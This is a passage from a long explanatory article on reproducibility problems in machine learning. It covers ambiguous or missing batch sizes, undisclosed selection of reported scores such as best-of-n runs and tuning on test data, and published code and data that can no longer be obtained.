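The best learning rates did not consistently follow the linear or square-root scaling rule, and in some cases they fell as the batch size grew. Shallue and colleagues therefore recommend retuning all the optimisation settings whenever the batch size changes. A reader who has guessed the batch size cannot rely on a scaling rule to correct the learning rate. Shallue and colleagues chose their search ranges by hand, and they acknowledge that these may not have suited every batch size equally well.

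Shallue et al. (2019) found no evidence that larger batches necessarily reduce accuracy. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, also tuned carefully but found that small or moderately large batches substantially outperformed very large ones on test data, even with the same number of updates and even when the large batches achieved a lower training loss.

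The findings are easier to reconcile if gradient noise limits overfitting, the tendency of a network to fit its training examples at the expense of new ones. Other techniques can then partly replace the noise. Shallue's team found that label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less certain answers, reduced ResNet-50's error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no apparent effect at small ones. A reader who guesses too large a batch size may therefore also need a technique that the original experiment did not use.

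### What a stated batch size can mean

Even when a paper gives a batch size, the number may be ambiguous. Training often splits each batch across several GPUs, and researchers may report either the size per GPU or the total. Gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several smaller batches before each weight update, can create the same ambiguity.

Suppose a paper reports "batch size 32", eight GPUs and accumulation over four steps. Readers could take the number in four ways:

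| What "32" covers | Total batch size | Updates in 90 ImageNet epochs |
|---|---|---|
| The whole update | 32 | 3,600,000 |
| One accumulation step across all GPUs | 128 | 901,000 |
| One GPU's share of the whole update | 256 | 450,000 |
| One GPU's share of one accumulation step | 1,024 | 113,000 |

The way a program combines gradients can also change the effective learning rate. Goyal and colleagues point out that standard communication software adds the gradients from different GPUs, whereas the correct update uses their average. If a program averages the loss on each of eight GPUs and then adds those gradients, the total is eight times too large. A reported learning rate of 0.1 then acts like 0.8, but weight decay, which the program applies separately, keeps its original strength.

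With batch normalisation, results depend on how the batch is split among GPUs as well as on its total size. Goyal's team kept 32 images per GPU at every total batch size and regard this number as a hyperparameter of batch normalisation. Shallue and colleagues suggest that a change in this number may explain an influential earlier finding that large batches reduce accuracy, because the researchers who reported it had presumably normalised over the full batch each time. Gradient accumulation creates the same problem, since the program normalises each smaller batch separately. Goyal's team confirmed that accumulation on one server gave results equivalent to training on many GPUs.

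The batch size also changes the training task in contrastive learning, a way of training networks without labels. In a common version, the program makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to match each copy with its partner among all the copies in the batch. A batch of N images gives each copy 2N − 2 wrong candidates, which is 510 for 256 images and 8,190 for 4,096. A reader who uses a smaller batch therefore trains on an easier matching problem.

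Language-modelling researchers may measure batch size in sentences, longer sequences or tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). Shallue's team counted sentences, which averaged about 20 tokens in one of their datasets, so a batch of 64 would hold roughly 1,300 tokens. A batch of 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens holds 262,144 tokens, about 200 times as many.

Batch size is also ambiguous in reinforcement learning, where a language model writes answers to prompts and a program or another model scores them. A batch of 1,024 answers could contain one answer to each of 1,024 prompts or 16 answers to each of 64. The second batch covers far fewer prompts but lets the training program compare answers to the same prompt. The program may also split the batch into parts and go through it several times. With parts of 128 answers and four passes, one batch produces 32 updates. To repeat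 such a run, a reader needs the number of prompts, the number of answers per prompt, the size of each part and the number of passes.

### Batch sizes in language-model training

Guessing a missing batch size can change a result even when the other settings are tuned to match. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained language models repeatedly on the same billion tokens of text and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each batch size. A model with 1.5 billion weights reached its lowest validation loss, 2.977, with batches of 64 sequences. Its best loss with 512 sequences was 3.124, and sizes below 64 also did worse than 64. Late in training, the larger batch had a lower loss on the training text but a higher one on new text, which supports the view that gradient noise limits overfitting.

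Published recipes for models of similar size use batches of 512 to 2,048 sequences. Min also applied two formulas from earlier research on models that see their data only once, which gave batches of 747,000 and 1.23 million tokens, between three and five times the best size in the experiments. A reader who used either formula to fill in a missing batch size would probably get a worse model. Min tested only models with up to 1.5 billion weights and data pools of up to three billion tokens, so the best size could differ for much larger models.

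The most suitable batch size can also change during a single run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) studied the critical batch size, which is the largest batch size that does not noticeably slow learning per token. They continued training from saved checkpoints of OLMo models, trying several batch sizes from each checkpoint for two billion tokens. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each.

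Merrill's team then trained OLMo 1B on 608 billion tokens, starting with 1,024 documents per batch and doubling that number after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. Counting a final stage in which the learning rate fell to zero, this schedule used 43% fewer updates than a constant batch size of 1,024. It reached a slightly lower training loss but did slightly worse on question-answering tasks.

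A paper that reported only the final batch size of 4,096 would describe about the last sixth of this run. A reader who used 4,096 throughout would make about 36,000 updates before the final stage instead of 86,000. Merrill's team tried that too, and that run had the highest training loss of the three after the final stage.

Gradients don't provide a reliable way to calculate a missing batch size. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) introduced a way to estimate the critical batch size from how much gradients vary between examples. But the estimate depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is unknown when the batch size is missing. Merrill and colleagues also found that the estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude for both OLMo models they tested.

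An unreported batch size may not have been the most efficient one. According to *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (2024), researchers choose large batch sizes mostly based on the hardware they have.

A paper can make up for a missing batch size by giving the rule that produced it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) calculates each run's batch size in tokens as 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the total number of training tokens, then subtracts 20% and rounds down to a power of two. For a run of one billion tokens, the formula gives about 389,000, and the final batch size is 262,144 tokens.

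### How often papers omit the batch size

*Variability and reproducibility in deep learning for medical image segmentation* (Renard, Guedria and colleagues, 2020) examined 23 papers, mostly from 2014 to 2017, on neural networks that outline tissues or tumours in medical images. Twelve never mentioned the batch size, three mentioned it without giving a value, and eight gave a value. Six papers gave a learning rate but not the batch size needed to interpret it, although one of these had public code that contained the batch size.

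The problem was still common several years later. *Standardizing Your Training Process for Human Activity Recognition Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 102 papers from 2021 to mid-2023 on recognising people's activities from wearable sensors and found that 45% did not give a batch size. Both reviews cover applied fields, and Pineau's 2018 survey of reinforcement-learning papers suggests that omissions may be rarer elsewhere.

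Common practice in a field is a poor guide to a missing batch size. Among the activity-recognition studies that searched for a good batch size, half chose 64 and half chose more than 400. Huang's team built baselines from the most frequent settings in the papers, yet used a batch size of 64 in one experiment and 256 in another. *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* (2020) found batch sizes from 2 to 81, most often 8, in studies that detect COVID-19 from medical images.

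Some papers let software choose the batch size and do not report the value. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* describes the batch size of its segmentation model only as "framework-determined". The framework is nnU-Net, which configures its own training. To find the value, a reader would have to run the same version of nnU-Net on the same data or obtain the original training logs.

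## Undocumented selection of the reported result

A reader who knows every hyperparameter may still be unable to reproduce a published score without knowing how it was selected. Researchers usually train many networks and report the results of a few. Of the 101 reproducibility papers that Raff and colleagues sorted, 19.8% were mainly about choosing between models, the largest share of any topic.

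### From many runs to one table cell

Suppose a team tries 20 combinations of hyperparameters, trains each with five seeds and saves a checkpoint after each of 90 epochs. It then has 9,000 sets of weights to choose from, and its paper may report the accuracy of only one. The table lists the decisions that lead to the reported accuracy.

| Step | What the team decides | What a reader cannot tell if the paper omits it |
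|---|---|---|
| Search space | Which hyperparameters to vary, and within what limits | Whether a losing method was worse or the search left out the values it needed |
| Tuning budget | How many combinations to try | Whether the baseline had as many chances as the new method |
| Data for tuning | Which examples to score the candidates on | Whether the score is a fair estimate for new data |
| Early stopping | When to end a run because its score has stopped improving | How long training lasted, and whether test data influenced it |
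| Checkpoint | Whether to use the last one or the best one | Which weights produced the score |
| Seeds | Whether to report an average, a single run or the best run | Whether an ordinary rerun should match |
| Test-time additions | Whether to combine several predictions for each example | How much of the score comes from the method itself |

Most papers leave out much of how they searched for hyperparameters. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing. Of these, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 14% described the search strategy, 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the limits of the search. In Pineau's survey of reinforcement-learning papers, a similar share, 20%, described how hyperparameters were chosen.

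### The arithmetic of reporting the best run

Training the same network with different seeds gives a spread of scores, and the best of them is higher than a typical one. If F(x) is the probability that one run scores at most x, the probability that n independent runs all score at most x is F(x)ⁿ. From this, *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) derives the expected best score:

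E[best of n] = ∫ x × n × f(x) × F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here f is the probability density of a single run's score. If scores are normally distributed, the result is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The last column of the table applies this to runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

| Number of runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Points added |
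|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |

If a paper reports the best of 50 seeds, a reader who reruns the experiment with new seeds should expect a score 0.67 points lower on average, even with every setting correct. Selection can also make one of two identical methods look better. If one team reports the best of 50 runs and another reports the best of ten, the first team's result will be about 0.21 points higher on average.

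Part of the gain from a hyperparameter search lasts, because better settings also help the next person who uses them. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across settings and 0.3 points across seeds, and the two effects are independent and normal. The combined standard deviation is 0.5, so the best of ten runs is expected to be 0.77 points above the mean. Settings account for 0.16/0.25 of the variance and therefore 64% of the gain, or 0.49 points. The other 0.28 points are luck, and should disappear on average when the winning settings are rerun with a new seed.

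Choosing the best run on validation data and reporting its test score reduces the effect of luck. If validation and test scores have the same spread and a correlation of ρ across runs, the expected gain in the test score is ρ times the figure in the table. If runs differ only in seed and ρ = 0.5, the expected gain from taking the best of ten is 0.23 points instead of 0.46. Researchers who use the ImageNet validation images both to choose the run and to report its accuracy lose this protection.

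Researchers can also select the reported result from the checkpoints of a single run, but 90 checkpoints are equivalent to fewer than 90 independent draws because their accuracies are correlated. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, measured a correlation of 0.73 between the validation accuracies of successive checkpoints on one common measure.

### Expected validation performance

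Instead of a single best score, Dodge and colleagues propose reporting the score that a researcher should expect from the best of n trials, for every n up to the number of trials that the team ran. The calculation needs no extra training, because it uses the validation scores from the team's own search:

E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

The sum runs over the distinct scores v that the search produced. P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and P(V < v) is the share that scored less than v. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) restates the derivation because the original contained inaccuracies.

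Suppose five randomly chosen settings reach validation accuracies of 88%, 90%, 91%, 92% and 94%. For a budget of two trials, the weight of the top score is 1² − 0.8² = 0.36. The weights of the others, from the highest down, are 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. The expected best is

0.36 × 94 + 0.28 × 92 + 0.20 × 91 + 0.12 × 90 + 0.04 × 88 = 92.1%

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is slightly too low. The formula is equivalent to drawing scores with replacement, so it counts cases in which both trials are the same run. They instead average the maximum score over all groups of n different runs. Among the ten possible pairs in the example, the 94% run is the best in four, the 92% run in three, the 91% run in two and the 90% run in one, so the estimate is 92.4%.

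| Budget | Formula by Dodge and colleagues | Unbiased version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trial | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| 2 trials | 92.1% | 92.4% |
| 3 trials | 92.7% | 93.1% |
| 5 trials | 93.3% | 94.0% |

The bias can reverse a comparison. In a simulation based on real document-classification results, Tang and colleagues found that, with 25 trials, the original formula on average ranked a simple network above a better recurrent one for budgets of 20 or more. They also found that 95% confidence intervals made by bootstrapping (resampling the observed scores) contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20.

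Despite this flaw, the curves show how conclusions depend on the budget. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with a neural network on sentences labelled by sentiment, running 50 trials of each. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network had higher expected accuracy with larger budgets. If a paper reported only the best of 50 trials, the neural network would appear better, but a reader with time for five trials would probably find logistic regression more accurate.

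The method can also estimate how much tuning went into an older result. For BiDAF, a question-answering network whose paper did not describe its tuning, the expected best score matched the published one only after 55 random trials, or about 18 days of computing on one GPU. The original team may have needed fewer trials if experience guided its choices. Such estimates depend on the search space, which Dodge's team had to choose itself.

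### Search spaces and tuning budgets

The choice of search space can determine which method performs best. Adam can approximate gradient descent with momentum if its constant ε is very large, because the denominator √v + ε is then almost the same for every weight and the update becomes a momentum step with a learning rate of η/ε. With enough tuning, Adam should never do worse than momentum, yet several studies had found that it did.

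Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, repeated part of a 2017 study by Wilson and colleagues, using its code. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, they reproduced the original result, in which Adam had a higher test error on CIFAR-10. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimisers reached nearly the same error. They also repeated a comparison from another study, which trained a language model on *War and Peace*. Plain gradient descent was slightly ahead when they tuned only the learning rate, but Adam was ahead when they tuned everything.

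These reproductions succeeded, but the original conclusions about the optimisers did not hold in a larger search space. The best values of ε in the experiments by Choi and colleagues spanned ten orders of magnitude. For ResNet-50 they used NAdam, a relative of Adam, with ε = 9,475 and reached 77.1% accuracy. A reader who assumed the usual default of 10⁻⁸ would in effect be testing a different optimiser.

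Even a carefully reported tuning budget may leave out some of the work. Choi's team chose its final search spaces after one or sometimes two preliminary rounds of trials, and acknowledges that earlier experience with the networks also shaped its guesses. The team published the initial search spaces, but that earlier experience is hard to quantify.

Unequal budgets have also made new methods look better in neural architecture search, in which a program searches for a good network layout. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, examined 12 papers from leading conferences and found none they could reproduce exactly. None supplied the random seeds, five released neither the search code nor the evaluation code, and two tuned their final networks without documenting how.

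The paper introducing DARTS, a leading search method, compared its result with the best of only eight random layouts. On a language-modelling task, DARTS reached a perplexity of 55.7 and the random baseline 59.4. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Li and Talwalkar gave random search the same two days of GPU time but stopped unpromising layouts early, which let them try more than 300. Their baseline reached 56.4, reducing DARTS's lead from 3.7 points to 0.7.

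The DARTS procedure selects the best of four searches for the final, longer training. The four searches had an average intermediate perplexity of 65.1, and the best had 63.4. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the procedure, they obtained an average of 66.0 and a best of 64.0. They commend the DARTS paper for disclosing the four searches, since most of the other papers gave only the best layout, presumably from a single search. Li and Talwalkar also ran their own method twice with different seeds. The best intermediate perplexities were almost equal, at 63.8 and 63.9, but after full training the test perplexities were 55.5 and 56.5.

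The way a search picks its next trial can also bias the performance estimate. Fostiropoulos and colleagues tested six strategies on a database of 39,419 completed training trials, so they could compare each strategy's estimate of ResNet performance with the known value. Random sampling overestimated it by 5.79%, and a more evenly spaced version by 8.06%. The tree-structured Parzen estimator, a popular adaptive method, overestimated it by 197.62%. This method concentrates its trials where earlier scores were good, so its results don't fairly represent what the network usually achieves.

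Those percentages need caution. The scale cannot be plain accuracy, because an estimate 198% higher than an accuracy above 34% would exceed 100%. The paper is also inconsistent about another strategy, which underestimates performance according to the text but overestimates it by 48.90% according to the figure. The experiment supports the narrower point that researchers should not compare two methods tuned with different strategies. It also limits where the formula by Dodge and colleagues applies, since the formula assumes independent random trials and so does not cover scores from an adaptive search.

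Some researchers think such comparisons give tuning too much weight. *How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) argues that random search can make optimisers look worse than they are in practice. The objection is reasonable, because few people start a project with no idea of a good learning rate, and it may justify a narrower search space or a smaller budget. But readers still need to know which space and budget the researchers used.

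### Tuning on the test set

A team can legitimately try 200 settings, choose one using validation data, score it once on test data and report all of this. If the team uses the test data to choose, the reported score is not a fair estimate of performance on new examples, because the chosen setting won partly by happening to suit the test examples.

Acceptable model selection is harder to define in domain generalisation, where researchers train on data from several sources, or domains, and test on one the network has never seen. Validation data from the training domains may be a poor guide to performance on the new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven datasets under three selection rules in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), with 20 random settings per method and test domain. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

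The table gives accuracies on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label varies by domain. Ordinary training pools examples from all the training domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to learn features for which the same classifier works best in every domain.

| How the researchers chose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
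| On held-out data from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| On each training domain in turn, after training on the others | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| On held-out data from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM's score ranges from 36.3% to 70.2% depending on the selection rule alone. If a paper reported 70.2% without naming the rule, a reader who chose settings on the training domains would get 51.8% and might spend weeks looking for a bug. The ranking also changes, since IRM is level with ordinary training under the first rule and 11.7 points ahead under the last.

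Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call selection on the test domain an "oracle" and don't consider it a valid way to compare methods. They still include it, but evaluate on the test domain only once for each of the 20 hyperparameter settings, using the final checkpoint. They argue that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a specified way to choose its hyperparameters. Averaged over all seven datasets, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the selection rules.

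Selection on test data was common in metric learning, where researchers train networks to place similar images close together, so that a search for one photograph of a bird finds others of the same species. Musgrave and colleagues report that in most papers, researchers trained on half of the classes and tested on the other half, with no validation set. They checked test accuracy at intervals during training and reported the highest value.

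Musgrave's team tested 14 methods with the same network, tuned them by cross-validation on the training classes and averaged ten runs of each. On CUB200, a collection of bird photographs, the contrastive loss from 2006 reached 68.1% and ArcFace, from 2019, reached 67.5%. Many papers had claimed relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss. Selection on test data was one cause of the exaggeration, but newer methods had also used stronger networks, and authors kept copying low baseline scores from earlier papers without rerunning the baselines.

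A result tuned on test data can be easy to reproduce. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural recommendation systems, which predict what a user will want to watch or buy. They could reproduce seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods often outperformed six of those. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), a larger follow-up, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible systems.

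Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues read the released code and found that two of the seven, MCRec and NeuMF, selected training epochs by their test scores. MCRec's code did this separately for each measure, so the precision and recall in one table row could come from different epochs, and perhaps no single trained network achieved both. When they chose NeuMF's epoch using validation data instead, it placed the right film among its top five suggestions 54.9% of the time on film ratings, compared with 55.9% for a well-tuned linear method.

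The choice of test data can matter as much as the choice of network. A third system, SpectralCF, was published with its split of the film ratings into training and test data. On that split, SpectralCF found 50% more of the relevant films in its top 20 than the best simple method did. The paper described the split as random, but popular films were far more common in the test data than random sampling would produce. When Ferrari Dacrema's team made its own random splits, SpectralCF found 18.4% of the relevant films, slightly less than the 18.5% found by recommending the most popular films to everyone. SpectralCF's developers did not explain the discrepancy when asked, so nobody else knows whether it was a mistake or a choice.

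### Additions at test time

After choosing a network, researchers can still raise the reported score by using more computation on each test example. Ensembling combines the outputs of several networks, and test-time augmentation combines one network's outputs for several altered copies of the same input. Both are legitimate if the paper discloses them, as the original ResNet paper did when it reported averages over ten crops of each image.

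Musgrave and colleagues measured how large the effect can be. They trained four networks for each method, each on different parts of the training classes. With the contrastive loss on CUB200, the four networks averaged 59.7% accuracy separately. Joining their outputs into one longer description of each image raised accuracy to 68.1%. This 8.4-point gain is larger than the 5.4-point gap between the best and worst of the 14 methods when scored separately. Some of the gain may come from the longer description, since accuracy also rises when a single network produces more numbers per image.

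Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a pattern they have seen in semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. Researchers present the basic version of a method on a dataset with public answers, where anyone can reproduce the score, then use undisclosed additions on a benchmark whose answers are hidden on a server. Hicsonmez and colleagues have also seen researchers leave difficult examples out of the test. If a network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 images correctly, dropping 100 of the images it got wrong raises its accuracy from 90% to 90.9%. The team does not estimate how often any of this happens.

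Researchers evaluating language models face a similar choice, because a model can attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of ten is correct is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Both numbers can be useful, the second when a program can test every attempt and keep one that works. A reader who sees only "97%" and gives the model one attempt per problem will get about 30%.

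Choosing which training run to report also affects published results for language models. According to Dodge and colleagues, the paper that introduced BERT, a widely used language model, did not report its tuning budget. A later team reached comparable test scores on the same benchmark by reporting the best of 20 or 100 random initialisations.

### Signs of selection in a failed reproduction

When a rerun falls short, the pattern of scores can help identify the missing step. If the published score came from the best seed, most new scores will fall below it, and a few may reach it. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, about 6% of new runs should match or beat an average best-of-ten score, and about 1% an average best-of-50 score.

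If a paper used an ensemble or test-time augmentation without disclosing it, reruns that omit it usually all fall short of the published score by a similar amount, which can be many times larger than the variation between seeds. A wrong hyperparameter can produce the same pattern, so a reader has to test for the undisclosed method. If adding a common form of test-time augmentation restores the published score, that is good evidence that the paper used it, but not proof, because the augmentation can compensate for a different error in the rerun.

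If the published result came from a checkpoint chosen on test data, a reader who repeats the training gets a final test score that is too low, but the test score at some earlier epoch matches the published one. Training logs from the original run would confirm how the checkpoint was chosen, which is one argument for letting reviewers check logs.

Tuning on the test set is harder to detect, because rerunning the authors' code with their settings on the same test data should reproduce the published score. The problem appears only when someone retunes the method on validation data or tests it on new examples, and even then a lower score may have another cause, such as harder examples. If the paper also omits how many settings the authors tried, a reader cannot estimate how large a drop to expect.

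## Code, data and models that can no longer be obtained

A reader who suspects that a published score depended on hidden choices can check the original code, logs or saved weights, but these are often unavailable. Some researchers never release them, others release only part of them, and some put them on a website that later closes.

### Code that authors never released

*Paper2Code* (2025) reports that only 19.5% of papers accepted at three machine-learning conferences in 2024 linked to GitHub in their abstracts. Readers of the other papers may find a link in the text, but many will have to ask the authors for the code.

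In 2012, Collberg and Proebsting thought they could defeat the analyses in a computer-security paper, and asked its authors for the program (*Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, 2016). Nobody replied. They began to reimplement it, but the paper left a variable undefined and included a formula that did not make sense as written. When they asked for clarification, one author answered, "I unfortunately have few recollections of the work". They then made a public-records request. The university could not find a confirmed copy of the code, but offered to search the authors' emails at a cost of $2,263.66.

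Collberg and Proebsting examined 601 papers from eight ACM conferences and five journals, nearly all from 2011 to 2013. They excluded papers that needed special hardware or did not rely on code, and some whose authors they had already emailed about another paper. For the rest, their assistants searched the paper and the web for code and then wrote to the authors. They obtained code that they could build, or that its authors said would build with reasonable effort, for 54.0% of these papers. The other 46% includes papers whose code was missing and papers whose code failed to build.

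They counted code as missing if it arrived more than two months after the request, or if the authors would share it only under a signed licence or in return for credit. A patient reader could therefore have obtained some of this code. The study's website, the University of Arizona's *Repeatability in Computer Science*, lists refusals separately from requests that received no reply.

Hicsonmez and colleagues list three common reasons for missing code, based on their own experience in machine learning. All three also appear in the replies that Collberg and Proebsting received more than a decade earlier.

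| Reason | What authors told Collberg and Proebsting | Response from Hicsonmez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The code needs tidying | They would share it once it was clean | If the code is untidy, the results probably are too |
| The developer left | Only one student knew how to run the program | Tidying should be part of the job, even for interns |
| The owner objects | A company, or several universities, owned the code | Companies can share weights and the code that runs them; academics should share everything |
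| The only copy is gone | Several disks failed at once | None |
| The code depends on other software | It needed a commercial tool or an obsolete operating system | None |
| Sharing takes too much time | Helping outsiders took longer than the group's own research | None |

Collberg and Proebsting give examples of these replies but do not count them, so the table does not show which reason is most common. They also cite Victoria Stodden's survey of people registered for the NeurIPS conference. Of the respondents, 74% said they were willing to share code after publication, but only 30% had put any on their own websites. The time needed to clean up and document code was among the most common reasons for not sharing it.

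Delaying a release to clean up the code can defeat the purpose of a reproduction. Readers can build on a rewritten program, but to verify the published numbers they need the version that produced them, even if it is untidy.

### Promised code and changed versions

Some authors state that their code will appear later or is available on request. In *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation*, Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues (2026) looked for the artifacts of 168 papers on programs that search for solutions by imitating natural selection. Several papers contained such statements, but the team could not retrieve any of the promised artifacts. They suspect that the authors wrote the statements when submitting and did not check them before publication.

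An online repository may also be an abandoned draft. Researchers at Brown University, who re-examined papers from the Arizona study, describe a student who set up a temporary GitHub account for a possible release. The student's team later decided not to release the code because they were transferring the technology to industry. The incomplete copy stayed online, where a web crawler found it and matched it to the paper. Anyone judging the work by that copy would have concluded that the code did not build.

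Even complete code may not be the version that produced the results. Collberg and Proebsting asked authors whether their published code was identical to the code they had run for the paper, apart from minor bug fixes. Of the 177 who answered, 83.1% said yes, 12.4% said no but could supply the right version, and 4.5% said they could no longer supply it. These figures probably understate the problem, since the question did not cover programs that were lost or still private.

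GitHub repositories are built to keep earlier versions, but a reader has to know which one to use. If a paper gives only the repository's address, readers must choose between versions that may score very differently, as those of the official PPO code do. If the researchers edited a file without committing the earlier version, the repository does not contain that version.

### What a partial release leaves out

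Authors who cannot or will not share everything often release the trained weights and the code that runs the model. Hicsonmez and colleagues call this a compromise that is usually accepted for companies. Readers can then recompute the published score and test the model on new examples.

According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, a reader who has only a network's weights can hardly tell what data or training procedure produced them. If the researchers had trained on the test images by mistake, the weights would still reproduce the published score exactly. The reader also cannot retrain the network with other seeds, and so cannot tell whether the released weights came from a typical run or the best of 50.

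If the training code is available but the preprocessing code is not, the reader can run the program but has to guess how to prepare the data. In the IMDB experiments described earlier, the score depended on the order of the reviews. A reader without the script that prepared the files could choose either order and might never learn that the choice mattered.

If authors release a model's code but not the script that produced the results table, readers may not know how to calculate the reported figures. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of common birds and 100 of rare ones, and a network correctly labels 900 of the common birds and ten of the rare ones. Its accuracy over all photographs is 910/1,100, or 82.7%, while the average of its accuracies on the two groups (90% and 10%) is 50%. Both are legitimate measures, and a column headed "accuracy" could contain either.

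Partial releases are common in the field Da Ros's team studied. Of the 168 papers, 62 came with some additional material, but only 18 provided both code and data. Some working links led only to the authors' test problems or to nothing relevant. Only three papers provided enough to attempt a full reproduction without contacting the authors.

### How often links stop working

Several teams have tested the links in papers to measure how much published code has disappeared. In *Computational Reproducibility* (2025), Blum and Schenkel tried to retrieve every GitHub repository linked on Papers with Code, a website that matched machine-learning papers to their code. In *Cited But Not Archived* (2024), Escamilla, Klein and colleagues extracted links to four code-hosting websites from 2.6 million papers, and more than 90% of these links came from the preprint site arXiv. Two smaller studies, *Research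 Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) and *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023), examined software engineering papers.

| Study | What the researchers checked | Share no longer available |
|---|---|---|
| Blum and Schenkel | 156,743 GitHub repositories linked to computer-science papers, in December 2024 | 3.2% |
| Escamilla and colleagues | Links to four code hosts in papers from 2007 to 2021 | 6.0% |
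| *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* | Artifacts of papers from 2017 to 2022, on any host | 9.4% |
| *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* | 342 GitHub repositories belonging to papers | 1.2% |

Age explains some of the differences. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* reports that 4.8% of links were dead for papers from 2022 and 29.8% for papers from 2017. If those papers were about one and six years old when the researchers checked, a steady loss of 5% to 6% a year would produce roughly this pattern. Timperley and colleagues had earlier found a similar difference in the same field, with 5.43% of links dead for 2018 papers and 26.47% for 2014 papers.

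Loss rates also depend on the host. In the same 2024 study, 32.6% of artifacts on temporary file-sharing drives had disappeared, compared with 11.8% on personal homepages and 6.4% on GitHub. These drives limit how long files stay shared, and homepages go offline when a domain expires or a researcher changes jobs. Escamilla's team found that 24% of links to Bitbucket, a smaller rival of GitHub, were dead, compared with about 5% of links to GitHub. Older papers may have used less durable hosts, so the yearly rate above could be too high for code that researchers put on GitHub today.

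Links in recent papers also break. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) reviews research on using language models to describe what programs do. It found that four of 17 studies from 2022, 2023 and 2025 had links that no longer worked.

These measurements miss some losses, because a link test shows only that an address still responds. An empty repository would pass, as would one whose code had changed since publication. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites earlier research in which more than 75% of the web references in scholarly papers led to pages that had changed since being cited. That figure covers web pages in general, and research code may not change as often.

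Code behind a dead link can sometimes be recovered from an archive. Escamilla's team searched web archives and Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, for copies of 2,823 dead repositories and found none for 932 of them, about a third. For repositories that Software Heritage had not saved before publication, the first copy came an average of 443 days after a paper first cited them. An author who deletes a repository during that time may remove the only public copy.

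*Toward Long-term Computational Reproducibility* (Escamilla, Rampin and colleagues, 2024) found that the archives were less likely to hold unpopular repositories. This limits the damage to the field, because researchers reuse a small number of programs heavily. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the most acknowledged 20% of repositories received 81.5% of all acknowledgements from other repositories. But a reader trying to reproduce an obscure result is more likely to find neither the original code nor an archived copy.

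### Anonymous links and services that close

Conferences often hide authors' names from reviewers, so authors share code for review through temporary anonymous links. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, checked 104 papers on using language models to test security flaws in software. On 8 August 2026, 59 of them (56.7%) had a publicly accessible artifact. Two other artifacts, on the anonymous hosting website 4open.science, had worked when Chen first checked but expired before Chen downloaded them. Such links lapse after the review cycle, so any left in a published paper will stop working.

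The link to a third anonymous repository still worked, but the repository was a copy of another project's benchmark. A test that only checked links would have counted it as available code.

When the code-hosting services Gitorious and Google Code shut down, every link to them in a published paper stopped leading to the research software they had hosted. *Referencing Source Code Artifacts* (2020) describes a paper whose program, parmap, was on Gitorious. Software Heritage had copied all of the Gitorious repositories, so readers can still recover parmap and its full history. Comparing the recovered code with the article showed that the printed listing had been slightly simplified.

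Papers with Code, the source of Blum and Schenkel's list, closed during their study. They downloaded its data in November 2024 and could still open the website in July 2025, but by the time they prepared the final version of their paper, its address redirected to Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Readers lost a place to look up code when a paper gave no link, though the closure did not delete any repositories.

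### Withdrawn datasets and retired models

An author who kept a copy of deleted code can usually upload it again. But if another organisation withdraws the dataset or model behind a result, the author may not have a copy, or may not have the right to share it.

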